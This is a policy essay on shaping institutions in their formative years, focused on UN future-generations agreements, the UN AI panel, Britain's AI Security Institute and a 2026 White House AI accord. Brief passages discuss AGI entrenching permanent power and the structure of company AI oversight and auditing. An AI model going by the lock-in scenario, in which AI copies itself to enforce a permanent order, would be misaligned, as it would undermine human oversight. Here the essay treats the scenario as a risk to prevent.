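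A related idea comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how governments choose what to work on. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon saw problems, policies and politics as three separate streams in policymaking. A "policy window" is a brief chance to join them, when people are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. According to the Commons Library, an online library for campaigners, a window can open when a new problem appears, the government changes or the national mood shifts. It can close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or people can't agree on a single proposal.

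A window may last only weeks, but a formative period can last years. A government might decide to create the biosafety agency during an outbreak, and its officials might still be writing rules and hiring staff long after the public has lost interest. An organisation that missed the window could still help them.

### Rivals at the drafting stage

A new agency has no staff whose jobs depend on its present methods, but other organizations already have interests in its subject. A health ministry may fear losing part of its budget, universities may fear delays to their research, and companies may want weak rules. Existing bodies sometimes resist a proposed one, as Scotland's children's commissioner did when the Scottish Parliament considered a commissioner for future generations.

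The first premise is also in tension with the third. If early choices last for decades, everyone with money at stake has a reason to fight over them, and a large company can pay for more lawyers and meetings than a small charity. Pierson warns that small differences in political resources can widen over time as the winners change the rules. For example, an industry that got one seat on the agency's board at the start might later use it to get a second.

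A small organisation would probably do better to work on features that its rivals overlook, such as which dangers an agency must study and how often it must report on them. Pierson mentions David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians who think like this won't fight for a clause about rare disasters, but they may not oppose it either if it costs nothing before the next election.

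However, clauses that nobody opposes may not change much. Campaigners who win a duty without the money to carry it out may achieve little. Welsh commissioners, for example, have conducted few formal reviews, partly because of their cost.

### Help for a body that may never open

The case for the second premise is that politicians often have too little time to design anything. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch, so somebody may need to prepare a solution in advance. This favours an organisation with a draft clause ready. The parliamentary group benefited from this when its staff helped draft the SNP's resolution.

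That example also shows the main risk, since Scotland never got its commissioner. Cairney and Zahariadis say that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them. Even if parliament creates the biosafety agency, the finance ministry may give it too little money to do its job.

In a hypothetical case where the agency has an even chance of never opening, changing the draft would have to be at least twice as easy as changing an established agency to be worth the same effort. If half of the new agencies that do open also lacked the money to act on the clause, it would have to be at least four times as easy. Entrenched interests could easily make an established agency more than four times as hard to change, so working on new agencies can be worthwhile even if many of them fail. Some of the preparation is also reusable, because a clause written for one agency may suit the next.

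An official with three weeks to finish a bill will probably call people they already know for help, so an organisation may have to spend years making contacts before it can be useful. This is one practical reason to work with the future-generations movement, which already knows many of the officials.

### How long institutions last

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (almost 40%) no longer existed by 2015, according to CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, a report on an EU-funded research project. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years.

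The figures look better as a share of all the organisations founded. About 8% ended within ten years and 20% within twenty. The 20% figure is slightly too low, because the youngest organisations were only ten years old in 2015. The risk of closure falls with age. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, eleven were still operating in 2015.

*What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, finds that external shocks are a leading factor in the closure of international organisations. Closures were especially common around the two world wars and rose again at the end of the Cold War. Technical and scientific organisations have lasted longer than others. The Universal Postal Union, for example, was founded in 1874 and survived both wars. Global organisations have also outlasted regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global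 ones.

An international body that set technical standards for DNA screening might therefore last quite well. Security organisations have a worse survival record, at least if those with successors count as having survived. A body that inspected weapons or military AI could collapse during a confrontation between great powers, when the world would need it most.

An organisation can also survive while doing very little. Only about half of international economic organisations are functioning, and the rest are either dead or "zombies", which exist on paper but are barely active. But almost half of the 218 dead organisations merged with another body or had a successor, so some of their rules may have outlived them.

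National institutions face different dangers, as the closures in Israel and Hungary showed. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that even constitutions, which their drafters usually want to last, have had a life expectancy of only about 19 years since 1789.

None of these figures measures how long a particular clause survives. An agency might keep its name for a century while ministers rewrite its mandate every few years, or it might close after ten years and pass its rules on to a larger department. The third premise is reasonable over a couple of decades, but history gives little reason to expect a clause to last for centuries.

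### Designing before anyone knows what works

An institution is easiest to change when people know least about how it will work. David Collingridge described the same problem for technologies in a 1980 book. Early on, people can change a technology easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. The biosafety agency could have this problem if its founding law defined dangerous organisms by a list of known species. The list might work well until somebody designed an organism that wasn't on it.

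The difficulty of learning in politics makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. If the agency failed to prevent an accident, its supporters would blame the budget and its opponents would blame the idea of having such an agency. Pierson notes that people tend to take in information that fits their existing view of politics and filter out the rest, so a bad design may last even after evidence against it is available.

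This is why Founders Pledge advises learning before making any reform permanent. Its investigators point out that a reform's success could depend on many minor decisions made in carrying it out, and they suggest trying reforms on a small scale first. The table compares their two investments over different periods, one starting now at 4% a year and the other starting ten years later at 4.5%.

| Years from now | Larger investment | How many times as large as the other |
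|---|---|---|
| 20 | The one that starts now | 1.4 |
| 50 | The one that starts now | 1.2 |
| 92 | Equal | 1 |
| 300 | The one that starts later | 2.7 |
| 3,000 | The one that starts later | 1.1 million |

Founders Pledge says the advantage after 300 years is fourfold, but that is correct only if we ignore the ten-year delay. Its general point that a slightly better reform easily outperforms a slightly worse one over a long enough period still holds.

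Few institutions last that long. If a war ended both the early and the late institution 50 years from now, the early one would still be ahead, and it would have worked for ten years longer. But if each institution lasts 23 years from its founding, the average for organisations that no longer exist, the later one does about 6% more good over its lifetime. Choosing the later one also leaves the country without any institution for the first ten years, so it could not help if the worst danger arrived in year eight. If those first years are dangerous, 6% more good is small compensation for the gap.

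The comparison also assumes that the opportunity will still be there in ten years. If the formative period has ended by then, the later campaign will face settled interests. If this halves what the later campaign can achieve at the start, it would take about 236 years to catch up, instead of 92.

Delays also matter more when important decisions come up more often. Founders Pledge notes that if a government makes a history-changing decision only once a century, introducing a reform a couple of years sooner will rarely matter. If decisions were spread evenly, the chance of one falling within those two years would be about 2%. If they came up every five years, the chance would be about 40%. AI policy may well be closer to the second case, because governments are making several basic choices about it within a few years.

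Campaigners can reduce the conflict between acting and learning by asking for an institution that is easy to correct. The biosafety law could give the agency permanent access to laboratory records, which it would need under almost any design, and let experts update the list of organisms every year. It could also require parliament to review the agency after five years. A review is safer than an expiry date because opponents can let a body expire without having to defend the decision, much as happened with Israel's commission.

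### Steering the long-term future

Some longtermists think institutions could soon become far more durable than any in the past. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, defines "lock-in" as the point at which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The paper estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

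One way an institution could become permanent is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Human institutions drift because their members die and new members have different ideas. If a government told an AGI to enforce a constitution, the AGI could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. Short-lived power could then become permanent in stages. For example, a dictator might seize power for ten years, use that time to secure twenty more, and acquire AGI within those twenty.

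If this is right, the third premise is much stronger than the historical record suggests, and the design of the first global body to govern AI could matter for thousands of years. Avoiding mistakes also becomes much more important. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would be authoritarian enough to make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Someone who considered only extinction would support the world government even though it lowers the expected value of the future.

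The paper therefore recommends postponing irreversible decisions where possible, putting reauthorisation clauses into major treaties, and preventing any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. These proposals are also for the formative period, but they are meant to keep a bad design from becoming permanent.

David Manheim (2025), in *…but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, doubts that anyone can steer the future over very long periods. Manheim argues that researchers can name the most plausible causes of extinction and have some idea of how to prevent them, but that the number of possible futures in which humanity survives is open-ended. The same action might improve some of these futures and make others worse, and nobody knows how likely each one is. Manheim also sees very little historical evidence about how to guide a civilisation over thousands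 of years, except by keeping it from going extinct.

Several readers disagreed, at least in part. Nick Laing listed people who had improved the future by changing the law in their own time, including those who won the abolition of slavery, votes for women and bans on poison gas. Laing also cited Obamacare, the US health-insurance reform, as a law that became hard to reverse because so many people benefited from it. Derek Shiller thought technology would make it easier to design institutions that perpetuate themselves. Tyler John argued that people could build very powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and so determine much of what happens later. Manheim replied that giving AI such goals is AI alignment, which most people would see as closer to preventing existential risk than to improving the future in other ways.

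Laing's examples are good evidence that a legal change can last for generations, but weaker evidence that anyone can plan its effects over thousands of years, since the abolitionists were trying to free people alive at the time. Shiller's and John's arguments depend on future technology, so historical examples can't show whether they are right.

A campaigner who wants a pandemic clause in the biosafety law does not need to take a side in this debate. The clause only has to last until the next dangerous pathogen appears. Most international organisations survive for a couple of decades, and the pathogen may appear within that time.

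Manheim's argument affects what campaigners should ask for. It is much easier to say how a duty to prepare for engineered pandemics would reduce risk than how a general duty to consider future generations would. The Welsh Act names no catastrophic risk, and the commissioner seems to have done little work on any. One case can't show that the Act's wording caused this, but it gives campaigners a good reason to get the danger named in the first draft.

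## Agreements on future generations at the United Nations and in the European Union

Between 2022 and 2024, United Nations member states negotiated a Declaration on Future Generations, which gave campaigners a chance to get catastrophic risk named in a founding text. The Simon Institute wrote down its aims early on, so we can compare them with what governments adopted.

### The opening

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a reform plan that member states had requested on the organisation's 75th anniversary. He proposed a declaration on future generations, a Special Envoy to speak for them, and a Futures Lab to study the long-term effects of policies. He also wanted the Trusteeship Council to look after future generations' interests. The Council used to supervise territories on their way to independence and has been inactive since 1994.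 The plan also included a regular report on global risks and an Emergency Platform to coordinate the response to global shocks.

Within a week of the report's release, Moorhouse and Balwit (2021), in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, told effective altruists that the UN was showing unexpectedly strong interest in existential risk. In the report, Guterres discussed existential risk by name and proposed both institutions for managing it and representation for future generations.

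The Simon Institute's staff thought this attempt had better prospects than the UN's 2013 report on future generations, which most governments had ignored. The General Assembly had agreed to take the proposals forward, and a pandemic had just shown why they might matter. But no country had yet come forward to champion them, and Russia had complained that an elite, rather than member states, might set the agenda.

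### The Simon Institute's plan

The Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (July 2022) counts 69 proposals in *Our Common Agenda*. The staff considered 15 relevant to their work and seven particularly relevant and tractable: the Declaration, the envoy, the risk report, a Global Digital Compact, an advisory board on international cooperation, and two summits.

They gave two reasons for getting involved. The opportunity was unprecedented, and because of path dependence, any new bodies and processes could support future generations for decades. They saw that path dependence could also work against them, since the ideas might be diluted or stigmatised if the effort failed.

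The Institute also wanted the proposals on future generations and those on existential risk to inform each other. Its staff feared that governments would otherwise treat future generations superficially and neglect existential risk. The same reasoning supports an alliance between the two communities beyond this negotiation.

The staff wanted the Declaration itself to cover existential and global catastrophic risks, and they wanted "future generations" to include unborn people up to and beyond 2100.

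The Institute planned to spend low to medium resources on the Declaration, low resources on the envoy, and much more on the advisory board and the risk report. The Declaration is therefore a reasonable test of what an outside group could get from these talks, but a poor test of the Institute's work as a whole.

### How existential risk disappeared before the first draft

The ambassadors of the Netherlands and Fiji began consultations in June 2022 and submitted an "elements paper" that September, which gathered ideas for the Declaration. They had received 75 written submissions, according to the covering letter by Brandt and Prasad (2022). Jamaica's ambassador took over from Fiji's in March 2023.

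Guterres built on their work in a UN policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023). He reported that some states wanted the Declaration to commit them to identifying, managing and monitoring existential risks. He recommended that governments recognise "an era of existential threats, catastrophic risks" and several other problems, and commit to humanity's continued existence.

That commitment would have filled the gap in the Brundtland formula, which takes for granted that there will be future generations. It would hardly have been radical, since Guterres took it from a declaration that the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted in 1997.

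Outside experts asked for something similar. In *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023), including Toby Ord, wanted a short text on a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk, and long-term development. They warned that the drafters would come under pressure to string together "parochial interests and pet issues".

By June 2023, after several months of meetings with governments, the ambassadors had listed nine guiding principles in the UN's *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*. Existential risk was no longer included. The closest principle concerned preparation for "future global shocks", while others dealt with peace, human rights, poverty, gender equality and the environment.

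The ambassadors gave no reason for the omission. The most likely explanation is that governments wanted the Declaration to follow from and match the outcome of a summit that September on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Those goals cover subjects such as poverty, health and education, so a Declaration that matched them would cover the same subjects. Campaigners who waited for the first draft in March 2024 were nine months late in contesting the omission.

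### From the first draft to the adopted text

The table compares Guterres's brief with the UN's *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*, *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* and final *Declaration on Future Generations*.

| Version | Existential or catastrophic risk | Special Envoy | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's brief, March 2023 | Recognise both, and commit to humanity's survival | Endorse the appointment | A commission or forum |
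| Zero draft, March 2024 | No mention | "Encourage" the appointment | Options include a regular forum and an annual report |
| Second revision, July 2024 | No mention | "Request" the appointment | Options include a review every five years |
| Third revision, August 2024 | No mention, but a clause on nuclear weapons | "Take note" of the proposal | One review meeting and one report |
| Adopted text, September 2024 | No mention, and no nuclear clause | "Take note" of the proposal | One review meeting and one report |

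The definition of future generations hardly changed. In the 2022 elements paper and every draft, they are those that "do not yet exist" and will inherit the planet. This definition excludes today's children, sets no end date, and assumes that there will be people to inherit the planet.

States became more careful during drafting about attributing rights to future generations. The adopted text therefore gives less support than the zero draft to a legal argument that unborn people have rights. The zero draft would have committed states to guarantee "the rights of future generations" to thrive and to enjoy good health. By the second revision, they would ensure only an "opportunity" to thrive. The adopted text refers to a right to health in general, to be protected for the benefit of present and future generations.

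Meanwhile, the list of subjects grew from seven principles and ten commitments to ten principles and thirteen commitments. Governments added family-friendly policies, physical education and the return of museum pieces to their countries of origin. Hale and colleagues had warned about this. Of their four subjects, only existential risk is missing from the final text.

Javier Surasky, an analyst who blogged about the talks, thought the first revision contained little that was new. In *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1*, Surasky (2024) found only one new commitment entirely about future generations, a promise to promote solidarity and dialogue between generations.

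In August the ambassadors tried to close the talks with a silence procedure, under which a text stands unless somebody objects by a deadline. Several delegations and one group objected. By 9 September two delegations were still objecting, one over the paragraphs on families and nuclear weapons and the other over past injustices and migration (Surasky, *Declaration on Future Generations*, 2024). Apart from the one on nuclear weapons, none of these disputes had much to do with catastrophe or future generations.

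The nuclear clause is the most telling loss because it alone named a specific catastrophic danger. In the third revision, states promised to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons", and the text of 9 September made the promise firmer, but the Declaration they adopted two weeks later promised only peace and the peaceful resolution of conflicts. The ambassadors had warned that the clause might change because governments were also negotiating the subject in the Pact for the Future, the main agreement to which the Declaration is annexed.

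Governments clearly didn't object to the term "existential risk" itself. In the second paragraph of the UN's *Pact for the Future* (2024), heads of state declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". Earlier versions of the phrase appeared in the Pact's zero draft and its July 2024 revision. The phrase describes the situation without committing anyone to anything, which probably made it easier to accept.

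The Pact arguably deals with dangers and the Declaration with principles, and this division has practical consequences. The envoy would support the implementation of the Declaration, and the review meeting will examine what states have done about it. An official who wanted to work on engineered pandemics would have to rely on the Declaration's general clauses about preparing for shocks, making health systems resilient and reducing the risks of new technology. The Welsh commissioner is in roughly the same position.

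### What the Institute achieved

The Declaration uses the definition the Institute wanted, covering people born in 2150 as much as people born in 2050, although it doesn't mention any year. The Institute did not get existential or catastrophic risk into the text. It had also hoped that the two sets of proposals would inform each other, which they did in Guterres's brief but mostly did not in the later negotiations between governments.

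It is much harder to show that the Institute caused any of this. It had planned to take part in the consultation on the elements paper, where the definition first appeared, but the timing fits everyone else who contributed just as well. If all 75 written submissions had counted equally, each would have an attribution of about 1.3%, in Hilton's sense of a share of the work. Guterres insisted on the distinction between unborn people and the young, as did Hale and colleagues. The Institute's counterfactual impact is probably small too, since most specialists had long used "future generations" to mean unborn people.

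The words "existential risk" in the Pact are even weaker evidence of the Institute's influence, because Guterres was already using them in 2021, before the Institute had made its plan. The existential-risk community may deserve some credit for Guterres's interest, since Ord had advised on a paper for the same reform programme, but that credit would be for earlier work.

One contribution can be traced in Guterres's brief, where he said the UN should make "future-proofing" routine. He meant that its institutions should get better at protecting humanity's long-term survival and dealing with extreme risks. An endnote names the Simon Institute as an organisation developing a framework for this. But governments did not create the commission that was supposed to promote it. The zero draft still referred to reforms that would "future-proof decision-making", but by the second revision the negotiators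 had changed this to ensuring "evidence-based" decisions, which is much vaguer.

The record is better evidence about alliances than about the Institute. At the UN, governments left existential risk out of the Declaration, although parts of the future-generations movement wanted it in. The School of International Futures' *Long-term governance* listed existential risks among the key considerations for the Declaration. Peace Child International, another campaign group, complained that most commitments in the zero draft had little to do with existential threats, although they were all very desirable, "like motherhood and apple pie". This differs from the usual fear that the movement will dilute the message of existential-risk advocates, as other campaigners may have done in Scotland. Better relations between the two communities would not have been enough to get the subject included. They might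 also have needed a few ambassadors willing to hold up the text over existential risk, as others did over families and migration.

### The Emergency Platform

The Emergency Platform addressed catastrophes more directly than the Declaration, because it concerned what the UN would do once one had begun. Kosolapova, of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explained that Guterres had in mind "a set of protocols that could be activated" in a complex global shock. The Platform would not have been a new organisation, but if a pandemic spread or several harvests failed at once, governments, UN agencies and others would already know how to convene and who should do what.

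The proposal for an emergency platform also attracted criticism, some of which led to changes in drafts of the Pact. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* predicted that three questions would remain unresolved after the summit: who could activate a platform and on what grounds, what resources it would have, and how well governments would be cooperating by then. The answers would largely determine whether a platform worked in an emergency.

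So far, the UN has mostly done preparatory work. Its online tracker for this part of the Pact, *Action 54(a)*, records that officials set up an internal task team by April 2025. By June they had written a short paper that mapped existing mechanisms and defined the main concepts. The next step was to consult member states about improving the UN's approach. This might still lead to useful protocols, but an outbreak could begin before the consultation ends.

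Negotiators weakened both the Declaration and the platform. They lengthened the Declaration until it covered nearly everything, and they turned the platform from a proposal for action into a request for further study, even though it dealt specifically with catastrophe. Governments may have been reluctant to agree to the platform because letting the Secretary-General decide when there is an emergency would give him some power over them.

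### An envoy without a budget

Guterres had planned to appoint the envoy regardless of what the Declaration said, and for a while he seemed likely to do so. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes what happened next. Daniella Tilbury was Gibraltar's Commissioner for Future Generations and has chaired the international network of such officials, so she is a sympathetic source.

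A few weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, one of Guterres's senior officials, said that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks". In March 2025, Guterres said he would make it later that year, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. In June, the committee of member states that controls the budget declined to pay for the post. UN officials still finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal by July. The UN's tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and its reform programme, UN80.

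Governments had put off the question of money from the start. On the day they adopted the Pact and its annexes, the UN's secretariat told them that proposals on resources would follow in 2025 and later years, according to IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The Declaration only took note of the idea of an envoy, which left states free to do nothing. In the second revision, the Assembly requested one. Keeping that verb might have helped a little, because the Assembly's own budget committee would have found it more awkward to refuse the money.

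Two years after world leaders took note of the idea of an envoy, the proposal is still at the first step of the indirect route in the break-even example, which is creating the body.

Cheaper arrangements have made somewhat more progress. The UN is setting up a network of "focal points", staff in each of its agencies who are responsible for future generations. According to the UN's *Paragraph 31*, officials planned the network's first meeting for early 2026 and were writing guidance for agencies on applying the Declaration. In August 2026, Tilbury still described the meeting as planned, so it may be running late. Jamaica and the Netherlands have also convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, in which interested governments press for implementation.

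The next deadline is the start of the General Assembly's session in September 2028, when governments will review both the Pact and the Declaration. The Secretary-General will provide a report for the review of the Declaration. That report has not yet been written, so an organisation that wants catastrophic risk on the agenda could try to influence it, and could point out that the leaders who adopted the Declaration also acknowledged existential risks in the Pact.

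### The next Secretary-General

Nobody knows who will sign the report. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council had failed to agree on a successor after ten informal votes, according to dnoticias.pt's *Guterres considera "absolutamente essencial" rápida selecção de sucessor* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth with eleven votes in favour and four against, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Eleven votes would be enough if none of the five permanent members were opposed, but two of them had voted against her in the ninth round, according to Politis' *Στενεύουν τα χρονικά περιθώρια για την εκλογή νέου γενικού γραμματέα του ΟΗΕ*. The same article reports that the post will fall vacant on 1 January unless governments agree on a successor or a temporary arrangement.

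The candidates have campaigned mainly on other matters. Goldberg's *Can the Next UN Secretary-General Restore the UN's Role as a Peacemaker?* reports that all of them made peacemaking a priority. In August, Olara Otunnu of Uganda and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador presented their programmes to the General Assembly. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) mentions war, debt, the UN's finances and AI among their concerns, but not the envoy. Both candidates have very little support in the Council, so their views may not matter much.

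Guterres's successor could revive the envoy proposal, let it lapse, or give the work to an existing official. The proposal was Guterres's own, and the Declaration does not oblige anyone else to pursue it. A new Secretary-General who is short of money and has several wars to deal with has an obvious reason to put other work first. But peacemaking also reduces catastrophic risk, at least where nuclear powers are involved.

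### The European Commission's strategy

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as the EU's contribution to the Pact for the Future. Tilbury finds the contrast with the UN striking. Within eighteen months of the Declaration, the EU had a strategy, a commissioner responsible for it (Glenn Micallef, who also covers youth, culture and sport) and a date for a progress report.

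The strategy has three parts:

- **Fair Policymaking** commits the Commission to using foresight, impact assessments and public participation when it prepares policy. The Commission's existing "Youth Check", which examines how major proposals would affect young people, becomes part of its formal rules for making laws.
- **Fair Opportunities** covers education, secure jobs, affordable housing and health care, as well as the taxation of inheritances.
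- **Fair Places** deals with how far someone's prospects depend on whether they live in a thriving city or a declining region.

The Commission will also finish an index that tracks inequality between generations.

As Tilbury describes them, none of these parts is about catastrophic risk. They are mostly about fairness among people already alive. Fair Policymaking is the exception, since foresight and impact assessments could in principle cover a pandemic in 2060 or people born in 2100.

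The EU may have moved faster because it concentrated on young people alive today, who can campaign for themselves. The UN's own record gives this some support. In 2022 the General Assembly set up a Youth Office, which Guterres had also proposed in *Our Common Agenda*, while the envoy for people not yet born still has no budget. But governments approved the Youth Office before the UN's finances became so tight, which could also explain the difference.

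There are simpler explanations as well. The Commission can adopt a strategy on its own authority, whereas the UN's negotiators needed the agreement of nearly 200 governments. The Commission could also build on a Youth Check it was already using, instead of seeking funding for a new office.

Tilbury is also comparing a strategy that the EU has adopted with an envoy that the UN has not appointed. The gap is much smaller if we compare the strategy with the UN's Declaration. The UN took 27 months to get from the first consultations to the Declaration, and the Commission took about 17 months to get from the Declaration to its strategy. Whether the EU is ahead depends on whether the Youth Check and the index change any decisions. The Commission's progress report is due in early 2028, a few months before the UN's review.

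A focus on young people can include catastrophic risk. An 18-year-old today can expect to live until about 2090. On the risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, that person has about an 11% chance of living to see a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. Officials who check how a law on biotechnology or AI would affect the young could therefore consider this danger without mentioning people not yet born. The rules for the Youth Check may be a better place to ask for this than another declaration, because officials will have to apply them each time the Commission makes a major proposal.

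## New institutions for specific catastrophic risks

At the summit where governments only took note of the envoy, they also adopted the Global Digital Compact, the other annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. The panel first met about 17 months later, while the envoy still has no budget. Because the same governments made both decisions on the same day, this is about as fair a comparison as UN politics offers between a body with a specific subject and one that speaks for the future in general.

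### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its members serve three-year terms and plan a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

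The panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, but it has no power to regulate. Its mandate covers severe risks only as part of risks in general, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, ranging from agriculture to child safety. The panel's report does find that there are few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, went further in the press release and said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

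The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the members included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This makes the report harder to dismiss, but it probably also favours harms that have already happened over those that experts still dispute, such as loss of control.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes how governments designed the panel. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any such role for governments. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies out, although four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American ones. Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, they adopted a vague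 resolution that does not settle how the panel will make its own rules.

### Why the panel advanced and the envoy stalled

Lack of money at the UN can't be the whole explanation. In a January 2026 speech, *'Peace With Justice' Must Guide Organization's Work*, Guterres (2026) called the organisation's finances "totally unsustainable" but also promised to launch the panel within weeks. The panel was, however, cheaper to set up, because governments wanted UN bodies that already work on AI to provide its support staff. The envoy needed a new post, which the budget committee refused to pay for.

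The wording of the two agreements also differed. Governments committed themselves to the panel but only took note of the envoy. This difference may be more a symptom than a cause, because governments tend to use firmer language for things they already want.

Governments had good reasons to want the panel. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, and the panel does some of that work for them. When Guterres urged governments to act on its findings, he warned that they and their people would otherwise have less say over the outcome. He was appealing to the interests of people now alive, and governments can benefit within one term of office. An envoy would have spoken for future people, who can offer a government nothing in return.

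In these three cases, how much money and authority a proposal required governments to give up predicts its outcome better than how specific it was. The Emergency Platform concerns catastrophes much more directly than the panel does, but it has got no further than preparatory work. Governments had more authority to lose from the platform than from the panel, which only writes reports.

The existential-risk community was present. The Simon Institute had singled out the Compact in its 2022 plan, and Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control. But neither fact shows that advocates changed the panel's design. The main disputes were between blocs of states, over who would choose and supervise the experts.

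The General Assembly could abolish the panel with another resolution, or let it lapse by failing to replace its members. The panel is still taking shape. Its experts can publish short thematic briefs between their annual reports, so an organisation worried about loss of control could ask for a brief on that subject without any government having to amend the mandate.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

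Britain has built a body with much more technical capacity. Its early history is the best evidence in this section that people from the existential-risk community changed an institution.

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers said at first that it would help Britain build and adopt safe AI, a goal that was partly industrial policy. In November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. By then its main work was testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

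Between those dates, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair. He had published an essay that spring calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The advisory board he assembled included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked for years on how to keep advanced AI under control. The taskforce also worked with the Center for AI Safety, which had just organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

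These people held posts in which they could hire staff and choose what to test. But whoever in government picked Hogarth knew his views, so ministers may already have changed their minds. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and those companies were issuing their own warnings. I would guess that the advocates had a large effect on what the institute does and a smaller one on whether it exists.

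The argument was about public safety and, increasingly, national security. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, sat on the same advisory board. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It has kept its interest in loss of control over AI, and in 2025 it helped launch a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

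Legally, the institute would be very easy to abolish. It is part of a government department, no Act of Parliament established it, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. Yet it survived the UK's change of government in 2024. Hungary's ombudsman had stronger legal powers but survived a change of government only in a much weaker form. The institute's usefulness to the security services probably helps. It tells ministers whether a new model can help someone make a bomb, which gives it support in government that a commissioner for future generations lacks.

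### The American catastrophic-risk law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a statute, so only Congress can repeal it, but it created no permanent body.

The Republican senator Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters sponsored the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and presented it as a way to prepare the country for threats to national security. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, a huge package that legislators feel obliged to approve. That is an efficient way to pass a small measure, but the vote is weak evidence of how many legislators cared about it.

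RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the required assessment in October 2024. The assessment covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the following decade.

Officials don't have to produce another assessment for ten years. That gap hardly matters for supervolcanoes, but a judgement about AI from 2024 is already badly out of date. A requirement to update the AI chapter every two years would have taken few resources, and a small organisation might have secured one in 2022, when few people were paying attention.

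The Act defines both existential and global catastrophic risk, so its drafters knew the field's vocabulary. These definitions don't show who introduced the drafters to the terms, or whether the bill would have passed without the field's help.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration's arrangement for AI has no statutory basis. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically, as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

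The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
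| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to review compliance | January 2027 |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on December 31, receive no report during 2027, and still meet every deadline in the table. The accord also provides no common auditor or testing method for the six companies, so their results may be hard to compare.

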